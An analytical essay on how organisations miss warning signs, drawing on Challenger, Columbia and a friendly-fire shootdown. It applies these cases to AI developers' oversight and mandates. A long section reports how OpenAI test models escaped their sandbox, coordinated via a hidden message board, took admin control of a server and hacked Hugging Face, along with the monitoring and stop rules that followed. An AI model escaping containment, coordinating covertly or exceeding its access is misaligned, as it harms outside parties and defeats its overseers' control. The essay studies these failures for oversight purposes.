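The American sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began studying the Challenger launch, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She drew on about 122,000 pages of documents and 160 of the commission's interviews. In 1996 she published a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. In her account, NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged rings was routine (Vaughan 2006, *NASA Revisited*).

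Vaughan later helped investigate the loss of another shuttle, Columbia. Her chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains how careful people can come to accept such damage. Once engineers decided that the joint could tolerate some erosion, they took the next eroded ring as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. Damage that caused no accident became evidence for flying again, so the range of normal experience stretched like "an elastic waistband". Engineers also looked at each incident separately. Several clean flights might follow a bad one, and every mission produced other anomalies to deal with.

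Suppose a model being tested at an AI developer tries to reach a server it has no permission to use. The team investigates, finds the model was looking for a missing file, and records the behaviour as harmless. A few months later, another model does the same thing more persistently. The team now asks whether this resembles the earlier case instead of whether it breaks the original rule. Each judgement may be sensible, but after a year the developer is tolerating behaviour that would once have made it stop the test.

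Vaughan also describes structural secrecy, in which dividing an organisation into departments and levels hides information even when nobody means to hide it. After the cold flight of January 1985, managers at Marshall saw an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a risk. By the time the issue reached NASA's top launch review, the analysis had shrunk to one chart, which did not mention temperature.

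Normalisation and structural secrecy can look alike from outside, since in both cases nobody at the top acts. One way to distinguish them is to ask what people would have done with the full facts. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the Rogers Commission that if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup, he would have insisted on starting a new design immediately, which suggests structural secrecy. But in August 1985, officials at NASA headquarters received a detailed history of the damage, along with the conclusion that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next launch. This suggests normalisation, since more information probably would not have helped those officials.

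A board that suspects structural secrecy can ask to hear directly from the engineers. That won't do much about normalisation if the engineers have come to accept the problem. The board would also need someone to compare each result with the limit that applied before the first anomaly. The two problems also make each other worse, because the people most likely to find a result shocking are often outsiders who never see it.

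### Did the managers know?

In Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch, schedule and cost mattered mainly because they shaped what seemed reasonable to people who thought the joint was safe. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* says she set out to refute the usual explanation, a story of "amoral calculation" in which managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode their engineers. Managers who expected an explosion would have had little reason to launch, since losing a shuttle would disrupt the schedule far more than a delay.

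Vaughan also disagrees with Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, who compared the launches to Russian roulette. Someone playing Russian roulette knows they may be about to die, but NASA's staff decided on each launch separately and believed after each review that the danger was small.

Parts of the record fit her account less well. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but managers at that level apparently never learned of Mulloy's. Some engineers had also stopped seeing the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October Robert Ebeling, who managed Thiokol's work on the booster's ignition system, began a report with "HELP!" According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers had known, or should have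 known, that the joints were hazardous. That wording leaves open whether they acted in good faith, since some managers may honestly not have known about a hazard they should have recognized.

Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying at ordinary temperatures. He objected to launching at a lower temperature than on any earlier flight. Normalisation therefore explains the years of flying with damaged rings better than it explains the evening before the launch, when several engineers saw the danger clearly but could not prove it.

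### Are some accidents inevitable?

Turner and Vaughan describe failures that people could in principle have noticed and corrected. The American sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about some technologies. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it as a book in 1984. He called these accidents normal because the design of the system makes them inevitable, not because people get used to warning signs.

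Normal accident theory applies to systems with two properties. Interactive complexity means parts of the system can affect one another in ways that operators did not foresee and may not understand at the time. Tight coupling means a failure spreads before anyone can step in. In a system with both, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a patient-safety site's summary of the book of that name, notes that on this view a major accident becomes more likely over time, whatever people do to increase safety.

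Perrow's strongest point is that safety measures are also parts of the system and can interact with the rest of it. The shuttle's leak test, for example, was a check on the seals that helped to damage them. Challenger as a whole is a poor example, though, because a single part failed and engineers had warned that it might.

A large group of AI agents working together arguably has both of Perrow's properties. The agents can affect one another in unexpected ways, and they can do a lot before a person looks. But developers can loosen the coupling somewhat by making the agents wait for approval before certain actions.

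Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other researchers on high-reliability organisations studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations, which had far fewer accidents than their hazards would suggest. They found that staff reported small errors and treated them as possible signs of a larger problem, kept backups for critical tasks, and rehearsed emergencies. When something went wrong, whoever knew most about it made the decisions, even if that person was junior. The researchers credited these habits for the low accident rates. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan on the assumption behind this work, that a well-designed organisation can be "significantly more rational and effective than can individuals".

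The best argument for the high-reliability school is that these organisations exist. If management made no difference, a busy carrier deck should have regular disasters. Perrow's side can reply that an inevitable accident may still take a long time to happen. A plant that has a major accident once every 50 years on average has about a two-in-three chance of going 20 years without one. So neither a good 20-year safety record nor a single accident can settle the argument.

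Both schools also apply more narrowly than their popularity suggests. Bourrier (2011) points out that the high-reliability researchers decided at the start which organisations qualified, so their studies can't show how often the same habits failed elsewhere. Bourrier adds that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents. Perrow himself wrote that most accidents in risky systems stemmed from a major failure that someone could have prevented.

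*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One reason to agree is that reliability does not guarantee safety, since an organisation can carry out a dangerous procedure perfectly every time. Before the Challenger accident, NASA held its launch reviews on schedule and collected the required signatures. AI developers also have much less chance to practise than aircraft carrier crews, because each new model may behave differently from the last.

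The dispute matters most to an oversight body when it has to choose between improving how people handle a system and refusing to let them run it. Better reporting habits are a sensible response to the O-ring history. But if Perrow is right about a particular system, they will only postpone the accident, and the oversight body should ask for a simpler design or more time between steps.

### The cases where nothing went wrong

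Perrow objected that investigators examine systems that failed but not similar ones that did not. This objection applies to most of this research, including much of his own. Almost any large engineering project accepts some anomalies, so finding that a project accepted them before a disaster proves little unless one knows how common they are in similar projects that did not fail.

Suppose that 10 projects out of 1,000 end in disaster, and that nine of those ten had accepted earlier warning signs. If 891 of the 990 safe projects had also accepted them, the risk of disaster would be 1 per cent whether or not a project had accepted warning signs. If only 99 of the safe projects had, the risk would be about 8 per cent for projects that accepted warning signs and 0.1 per cent for the rest. Studies of disasters provide figures like the nine out of ten, but few studies count how many safe projects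 also accepted warning signs.

The Challenger record contains a comparison of this kind. In March 1984 George Morefield, chief engineer at another NASA contractor, told Mulloy that in ground tests of an older rocket, the Titan, gas had routinely broken through the putty and reached the O-rings. Over a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure. Morefield still thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's, and he recommended a panel to study the putty. But the Titan's record shows that sensible people could see gas reach the O-rings without expecting a disaster.

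According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA came to treat some anomalies as normal but sometimes stopped launches for months over others, such as wiring malfunctions, because these could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle. This suggests that people are most likely to come to see a warning sign as normal when the first few cases are ambiguous and do no visible harm. It also counts against the idea that NASA simply had a reckless culture.

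Drift is also much easier to see afterwards. A reader who knows that the O-rings failed can pick out the memos about them from all those that NASA's engineers wrote about other parts. Turner warned against using hindsight to judge decision-makers too harshly.

### Experiments on near misses

Experiments can avoid some of these problems, because the researchers choose who learns of a warning sign. Most of these experiments are about near misses, events that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not.

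In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager whose mission nearly failed about the same as the one whose mission succeeded, but gave a different rating to the one whose mission failed. In further experiments, participants who were told about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who were not. Those who knew about the near misses felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

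A success is some evidence that a system works, so feeling safer after one can be reasonable, but the evidence is often weak. If every shuttle launch had carried a 3 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successful launches in a row would still have been almost half (0.97^24 ≈ 0.48).

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A developer could easily apply this by having every incident report state what prevented serious harm and whether that was a safeguard or luck. For example, a report that a model reached an outside server but did nothing there is less reassuring once readers learn that nothing would have stopped the model from causing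 harm.

The evidence that people more often find near misses reassuring than alarming is a little weaker than AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, suggests when it calls the research "unequivocal". *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that narrowly escaping a loss changed how much insurance people bought and sold when they had to guess what others would do, but not how individuals valued the insurance on their own. The experiment involved markets, not safety reviews, but people in a review also watch one another, and a privately worried engineer may stay quiet because everyone else seems calm.

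## How a warning fails to reach anyone who can stop the work

After an engineer overcomes that reluctance and raises a concern, the concern still has to reach someone with the authority to halt the work, and that person has to understand it.

Technology companies usually escalate a warning in stages. A staff member or an automated monitor detects something odd. The on-call responder, who may be the only person awake, judges how serious it is. If it seems serious enough, the responder declares an incident, which brings in other teams and puts somebody in charge. That person or a manager above them decides whether to stop the work, and later whether to restart it.

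Until somebody declares an incident, a person who notices something odd can mention it to a colleague or post it in a chat channel, but nobody has to reply. So a lot depends on the threshold for declaring an incident. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but also raises more false alarms. Suppose staff and monitors at an AI developer notice 1,000 oddities a month in models under test, and five of them are signs of real danger. A low threshold might pass on 90 per cent of the dangerous signs and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Responders would then get about 104 alerts a month, of which four or five matter. A high threshold might pass on 40 per cent of the dangerous signs and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, giving responders about 12 alerts, of which two matter. They could read 12 alerts carefully, but they would never see three of the five dangers. With 104 alerts, they would see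 nearly all the dangers at first, but after a few months of false alarms they would start to skim.

Escalation also requires stop authority, the recognised right to halt a test, a training run or a release. Many people may be technically able to end a run without believing they are allowed to. A responder may also hesitate because stopping a harmless test wastes colleagues' time, and they all know who did it, whereas the harm from letting a dangerous test continue may come weeks later and to somebody else.

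Suppose a needless pause does the company 1 unit of harm and a model's escape does 500. The company is better off pausing whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.2 per cent, but a responder who mainly fears blame for needless pauses will wait for much stronger evidence. A rule can correct for this by expecting responders to pause when in doubt and to justify carrying on if they don't.

### The requirement nobody had for Columbia

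During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, in 2003, engineers wanted images of a damaged wing. Several NASA managers heard about this, but the request lapsed, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reconstructed how that happened.

About 82 seconds after the launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who reviewed the launch film the next day saw the strike, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit.

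The board counted three requests for images, each made by a different route. One came from Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage. He emailed his own engineering department to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for another agency's help. The managers running the mission had a separate chain of command, and because the request had not come through it, they assumed that engineers would like to have the images but that the flight didn't need them.

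On 22 January a manager who had heard one of the other requests did ask the military to start planning for the images. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, then asked colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them, a formal statement that the mission needed them. None of the people she asked had one, and the engineers who wanted the images never heard her question. NASA withdrew the request that day.

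Rocha's team learned that it had to show a "mandatory need" for images, but nobody explained how. The engineers needed the images to find out how bad the damage was, but could not get them without first showing that it was bad. Rocha drafted an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it. On 1 February Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. NASA later worked out for the board that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible, if managers had learned of the hole in the wing early enough.

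Most of the people in this chain could defend what they did. Ham asked whether anyone needed the images, and Rocha used a channel open to him. But NASA required a piece of paperwork before it would act, and the people with the most reason to file it did not know what it was.

### What people at OpenAI knew, from May to July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models left their test environment, which was meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and accompanying blog post.

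| Date | Who knew what | What they took it to mean | Who could have stopped the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and internet access that the company had not allowed | OpenAI has not said what the team thought, only that the company did not yet understand the wider implications | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | On-call responders traced a security alert to the test and found agents using a message board | Something that did not require them to stop the test | The responders gave advice; OpenAI has not said who had the final decision |
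| 4–6 July | A server failed. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board | A security breach through weaknesses they could repair | OpenAI took the server offline, so somebody had the authority |
| 7 July | Those leaders knew about the repairs, but still not about the message board | It was safe to resume testing | OpenAI has not said who approved the restart |
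| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to the test | Unexpected model behaviour, with no known link to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the test |
| 20 July | Responders compared evidence with Hugging Face | OpenAI's own models were probably the intruders | OpenAI blocked the test from running at all |

The models were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data.

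The decision of 27 June is the hardest to understand. The team in May may have seen only a fragment of the evidence, but the responders had connected the alert, the test and the message board, and they had two weeks before the intrusion began. OpenAI has published the responders' advice but not their reasons. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's report contains no employee's reasoning.

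One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks models to hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like expected behaviour. Responders may also have seen similar incidents before. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which would fit the normalisation of deviance described above. Neither reason fully explains what the responders had found. OpenAI meant these agents to work separately, but they were sharing a message board and using it to move through the company's network. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had taken control of the server the day before the alert.

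The leaders who handled the server failure made a more understandable mistake. As far as they knew, agents had exploited particular weaknesses, staff had fixed them, and the tests could go on. If they had known what the May team and the June responders knew, they would have had to ask why the models kept looking for ways out and helped one another find them, a question that repairing a server does not answer. The rebuild also cleared the message board, although staff had preserved the old server's storage. By 8 July, a day after testing resumed, the models were back on the internet and had a new message board.

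The responders of 27 June were on-call staff, and the leaders of 5 July were responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, so both groups were doing much the same job about a week apart. The gap between them was smaller than the one between an engineer and a board, and a log that showed the June alert when someone opened an incident about the same system might have closed that gap.

Stopping the test on 27 June might have prevented the intrusion, but that would have depended on what questions people asked before restarting it. OpenAI did interrupt its testing for about two days in July, and the models got out anyway.

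Stopping was also slow, even after OpenAI had decided to do it. The company began to halt the test on 19 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. The authority to stop a run is therefore less useful if nobody has a complete list of what is running.

### The charge of negligence

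OpenAI has admitted that its response was weak, in slightly different words in two documents published the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have", and named weaknesses in escalating early warnings as a contributing cause.

In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz called the episode a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure", though he gave OpenAI some credit for disclosing its role quickly. He also quoted the economist Samuel Hammond, who called it "unbelievably negligent". Hammond argued that OpenAI could have read everything the models did, and that if a company does not monitor its most powerful hacking model during a hacking test, it is hard to see when it would.

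Hammond wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed the decision of 27 June, so his complaint concerns the lack of monitoring. OpenAI has since confirmed that it had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and that it ran them on much of its other work but not on this test. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's monitoring also failed to alert the researchers conducting the test.

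Two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times article. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

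This warning reached people who could act on it, and they chose not to. That weakens the case for treating the whole incident as a problem of lost information. The emails described a general weakness, and no one could have learned from them that agents would be sharing a message board in May. But the executives knew they were choosing between a schedule and a safeguard. They may have believed in good faith that the risk was small, though an honest choice can still be careless, which is roughly what Hammond's word means.

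According to Yang Liang's (2026) summary for the Chinese site DoNews, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated internal channels for raising them. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most of the day-to-day security decisions. If so, identifiable people were responsible for security, but OpenAI has not said what either of them heard about the alerts in May and June.

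Even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, OpenAI employees told senior leaders and the board that lax controls could let outsiders, including foreign governments, obtain sensitive information, according to five people who spoke to Reuters (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026). Some employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The warnings show that employees could reach the board, but they were about outsiders obtaining information and don't show that the board knew anything about models getting out.

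Whether they will keep trying is less certain. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. One of those two, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, which helped examine the models' behaviour. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a joint letter, the three denied wrongdoing and wrote that colleagues were now "afraid to speak".

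OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the incident or to METR, and it may have had good grounds for them. But it has not published the specific reasons, and staff who don't know why their colleagues were dismissed can't easily tell what is safe to say openly. Some will then say less, even if the dismissals were fair.

### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a run

The remedies in OpenAI's technical report match the failures quite closely. The company is writing a list of model behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. With such a list, the team in May would not have had to guess whether a message board mattered. OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a response, and who may pause the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders affected by an incident and approve a restart.

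When the monitors that read models' reasoning flag something worrying, OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. They have a separate 30-minute limit to establish that the alert is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

So at worst, a dangerous run might continue for about an hour after a monitor caught it. In July the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. An hour would have been soon enough that time, though faster models would leave less time to respond. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

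The most important change is that, under the new rule, doubt is enough for a pause. On 27 June the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Thiokol's managers wrongly required proof that launching was unsafe on the night before the Challenger launch.

But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI had not finished defining them when it published the plan in August. The June responders recognised that the alert was real, correctly traced it to the test, and judged the behaviour tolerable. If the new severity list put the same behaviour one level below the most severe, they could judge it tolerable again.

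OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it somewhat overstates how well the monitoring works, because during the investigation the company improved its monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. A monitor usually does well on the case used to improve it. It is unknown how often the monitors would catch a different kind of escape, or how many false alarms responders will have to handle.

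Nobody outside OpenAI has published a study of the human decisions. Two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at the company and studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside their scope (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The conclusion that better rules would have helped therefore rests on the company's own account of why people acted as they did, which covers 27 June in one sentence.

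### What the safety committee heard

This account has so far involved only employees, not an oversight body. When OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, it said that the SSC, the board's safety committee, was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on the new controls (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*). The company has not said what the committee knew before then. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it informed the committee as each incident came to light, and what the committee did.

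If the committee learned in early July that models had taken control of an internal server, and it let testing resume, then it misjudged the warning or thought the decision was not its to make. If it heard nothing until the intrusion was over, its members could not have acted in time, and the fault lies in a process that left a takeover of the company's systems by its own models to the security team.

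OpenAI's new escalation plan may not settle whether directors hear about the next incident, because the published version sets no severity level at which someone must call one. It requires security and safety staff to take part in a response, but mentions the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) only as a body with general oversight whose governance process has reviewed the remedies.

Outside authorities may have had no automatic warning either. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, but only once a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the main model in this case was never put on the market. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had been released by the time OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the exemption may not cover everything that happened.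 In the US, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August.

A model's abilities can also trigger a stop, even if nobody has declared a security incident. Within days of the disclosure, AI safety experts said the escape might mean the models had crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's policy required a pause in development, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI paused some training in August. This trigger works in time only if the people investigating a broken server tell the people who assess capabilities that the models broke it.

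### Incidents that Anthropic found afterwards

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents it had found by reviewing its past evaluations. According to Not For Private Gain, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left the models in an environment without proper isolation. The group describes a similar problem at Meta and considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

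At OpenAI, people saw warning signs while the work was under way but did not get them to the right colleagues, or did not think them serious enough. The failure seems to have come earlier at Anthropic. Yang writes that Anthropic, Meta and Google did not know at the time what their models were doing. If so, they had no warning to escalate. Rules about who may stop a run don't help when nobody knows that it has gone wrong, so monitoring during the test is the more useful fix.

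Reviewing old tests cannot stop them, but a reviewer can consider several odd events together, weeks later and without a release date to meet. An on-call responder sees one alert at a time. If a review in mid-June had considered May's message board and May's unauthorised internet access together, OpenAI would have had more than three weeks to act before the intrusion.

The number of incidents each company has reported is weak evidence of which is safer. A developer that had ten incidents and found three would report fewer than one that had four and found them all.

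## How unclear mandates leave decisions without an owner

Better monitoring would give developers more warnings, but someone has to decide how to respond to each one, and people have to know who that is. An oversight body's mandate states in writing what kinds of decisions it may make, on which subjects, and when others must ask it. A gap, an overlap or an undefined trigger in a mandate can leave a decision without an owner.

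A mandate has a gap when no rule requires anyone to consult an oversight body about a decision. Suppose a developer's safety committee must approve every model before release, and staff start using an unreleased model to run the company's own servers. Because they aren't releasing the model, they don't ask anyone for approval, and they break no rule.

With an overlap, two bodies are responsible for the same thing and each assumes that the other is checking. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80 per cent of serious problems. A second reviewer who is just as careful and works independently would raise that to 96 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 40 per cent, then together they catch

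1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64,

which is worse than one reviewer alone. In this example the second reviewer helps only as long as each of them still catches more than about 55 per cent.

When a mandate doesn't define what triggers a review, everyone knows which body to ask but not whether a particular event requires asking. For example, a rule might require a review of every "new model" without specifying whether a faster version of an old model counts as new. The team that wants to launch usually decides, because the committee doesn't know the question has come up.

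### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone there to protect the Kurdish population. Their crews had flown more than 50,000 hours in about three years without a major accident.

Scott Snook, an army officer turned organisational scholar, reconstructed the shootdown in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). The fighter pilots made the last mistake. They flew past the helicopters, took them for Iraq's Soviet-built Hinds, and fired. But they had reasons to think no friendly aircraft could be there.

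| | What the fighter pilots expected | What the army helicopter crews did |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the zone | Nobody goes in before fighters have searched it | Often went in earlier |
| Electronic identification | Friendly aircraft reply with the code for use inside the zone | Kept using the code for outside it |
| Radio | Aircraft inside the zone use the zone's own frequency | Stayed on the frequency for aircraft on their way there |

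The army crews' habits made sense to them. The crews carried people to meetings in remote places and could not easily plan their day around the fighters' timetable. They had also entered the zone early many times without trouble.

Snook called this practical drift, the slow movement of local practice away from written procedure. Planners write detailed rules for the day when everyone's work has to fit together. On most days it doesn't have to, so each unit adapts the rules to its own job. The changes do no harm and seem too minor to mention. When the units suddenly do depend on one another, each expects the others to be following the written rules. Drift can therefore continue for years without producing a warning sign like the O-ring damage that NASA explained away.

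Controllers in an Air Force radar plane were the last protection, since they had been in contact with the helicopters earlier and could have corrected the fighter pilots. But their responsibilities overlapped. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. The helicopters were inside the zone but still on the en-route controller's frequency, so each controller could regard them as the other's job. Neither warned the fighter pilots. A court martial later acquitted the officer in charge of the controllers, the only person the Air Force tried.

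Snook studied a single accident, and most large organisations probably drift to some extent without such an accident. Still, although this operation had plenty of detailed rules, it was nobody's job to notice that two services had come to understand them differently.

### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI also shared a review procedure, run by their joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Microsoft described it in a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, dated 26 October in AGORA's archived copy, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023). Reaching the agreed capability thresholds triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". "Downstream deployment" presumably covers putting a model into a product such as Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Teams from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft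 then reviewed the finished product separately.

The paper does not give the thresholds or explain who decided whether a model had reached one. It also does not state whether a trial with a limited number of users counted as a release. The companies' private rules may have been clearer, and the paper dates from about a year after the events in dispute.

In 2022, Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024 (in an article republished by the NZ Herald) that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval first. By his account, the DSB learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching it more widely. Kokotajlo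 was passing on what colleagues had told him, but later accounts support his main point.

Knowledge of the test seems to have spread slowly and unevenly. Microsoft's staff knew they were running it. Some OpenAI employees suspected which model it used. The DSB found out afterwards from the product's behaviour. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors.

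Microsoft's statements have been inconsistent. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". In 2024 another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed Kokotajlo's account and told the Times that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. Microsoft has since reportedly reversed that denial.

Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently had unsettling encounters with the chatbot, known as Sydney, months before it became notorious. These encounters during early tests do not show that GPT-4 was involved, because an older Sydney had been running in India for two years. The case that it was involved rests on accounts from people who worked at OpenAI.

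One of them, Rosie Campbell, testified for Musk's side at the 2026 trial. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, and left when the company dissolved it in 2024. According to TechCrunch, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the DSB had evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people knew were being followed reliably.

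This matters even though, by her own account, little was at stake. If a team can skip a review whenever it thinks the risk is small, the team is deciding the very question the review exists to answer. It will often be right, but when it is wrong, the reviewers will not know there was anything to look at. A company can't review every small experiment in full, and a written exemption for small tests would have been reasonable, but nobody has publicly described one.

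How the test came about is still unclear. If the private rules plainly covered it, Microsoft's staff broke a clear rule and the mandate was not at fault. It is also plausible that the rules did not define what required approval. Microsoft's paper lists an "incremental release strategy" among the ways it managed Bing's risks, meaning that the company showed the product to a few people and fixed problems before showing it to more. Microsoft's product staff could therefore have seen a limited trial as a safety measure, while some people at OpenAI saw the same trial as a release that needed approval. Like the army and Air Force crews, each group could have believed it was following the procedure.

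At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman released OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Asked to assume that this was true, the nonprofit expert David Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. Whether or not Altman was honest, a clearly written rule for when a model needs a safety review would also have helped Murati in the episode Harrison Dupré recounts. She could have looked up whether the model needed one instead of relying on Altman's account of what the lawyers had said.

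### Whether a joint board can bind two companies

A joint board has only the power the companies give it. Its members work for one company or the other, and a panel of employees can't normally overrule a chief executive. To bind both companies, the board needs a contract that gives it a veto, control over access to the model, or leaders on both sides who have agreed to accept its decisions even when they dislike them.

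Nobody has published a contract that gives the DSB a veto. Microsoft's paper calls the process a review and mentions no power to refuse. Shaw, however, said that a predecessor to the safety board "reviewed and approved" the GPT-4 release of early 2023, which implies that the predecessor could have refused. Yet Microsoft's paper traces the DSB's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models they covered, so it is a little uncertain which body approved GPT-4 for Bing. Perhaps the companies had a process first and gave the board its name or final form later.

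In 2024, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held responded to Kokotajlo's criticisms by saying that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. Her published statement did not address India or explain what the DSB could require of Microsoft.

Controlling access would also have been difficult. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had licences to use them in its products. According to the Lokmat Times, which carried an agency report of a 2023 Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI urged Microsoft to go slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing, and Microsoft went ahead. Only a few teams at Microsoft could see the models' inner workings. Microsoft therefore made the decision, although OpenAI knew the model better and could only give advice.

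A joint board can still bring both companies' evidence together, and an executive would find its written objection awkward to ignore. Kokotajlo complained that the DSB rarely seemed to slow anything down. It might have judged, like Campbell, that the risk in India was small, or it might have felt unable to stop a partner that had already begun. Without a record of what it decided, outsiders can't tell whether it used its mandate and found the launch acceptable or didn't think it had a mandate.

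### Google's council and Axon's board

Advisory panels avoid some of these difficulties because the company openly keeps the power to decide. But their mandates can still be so loose that the company never has to listen to them.

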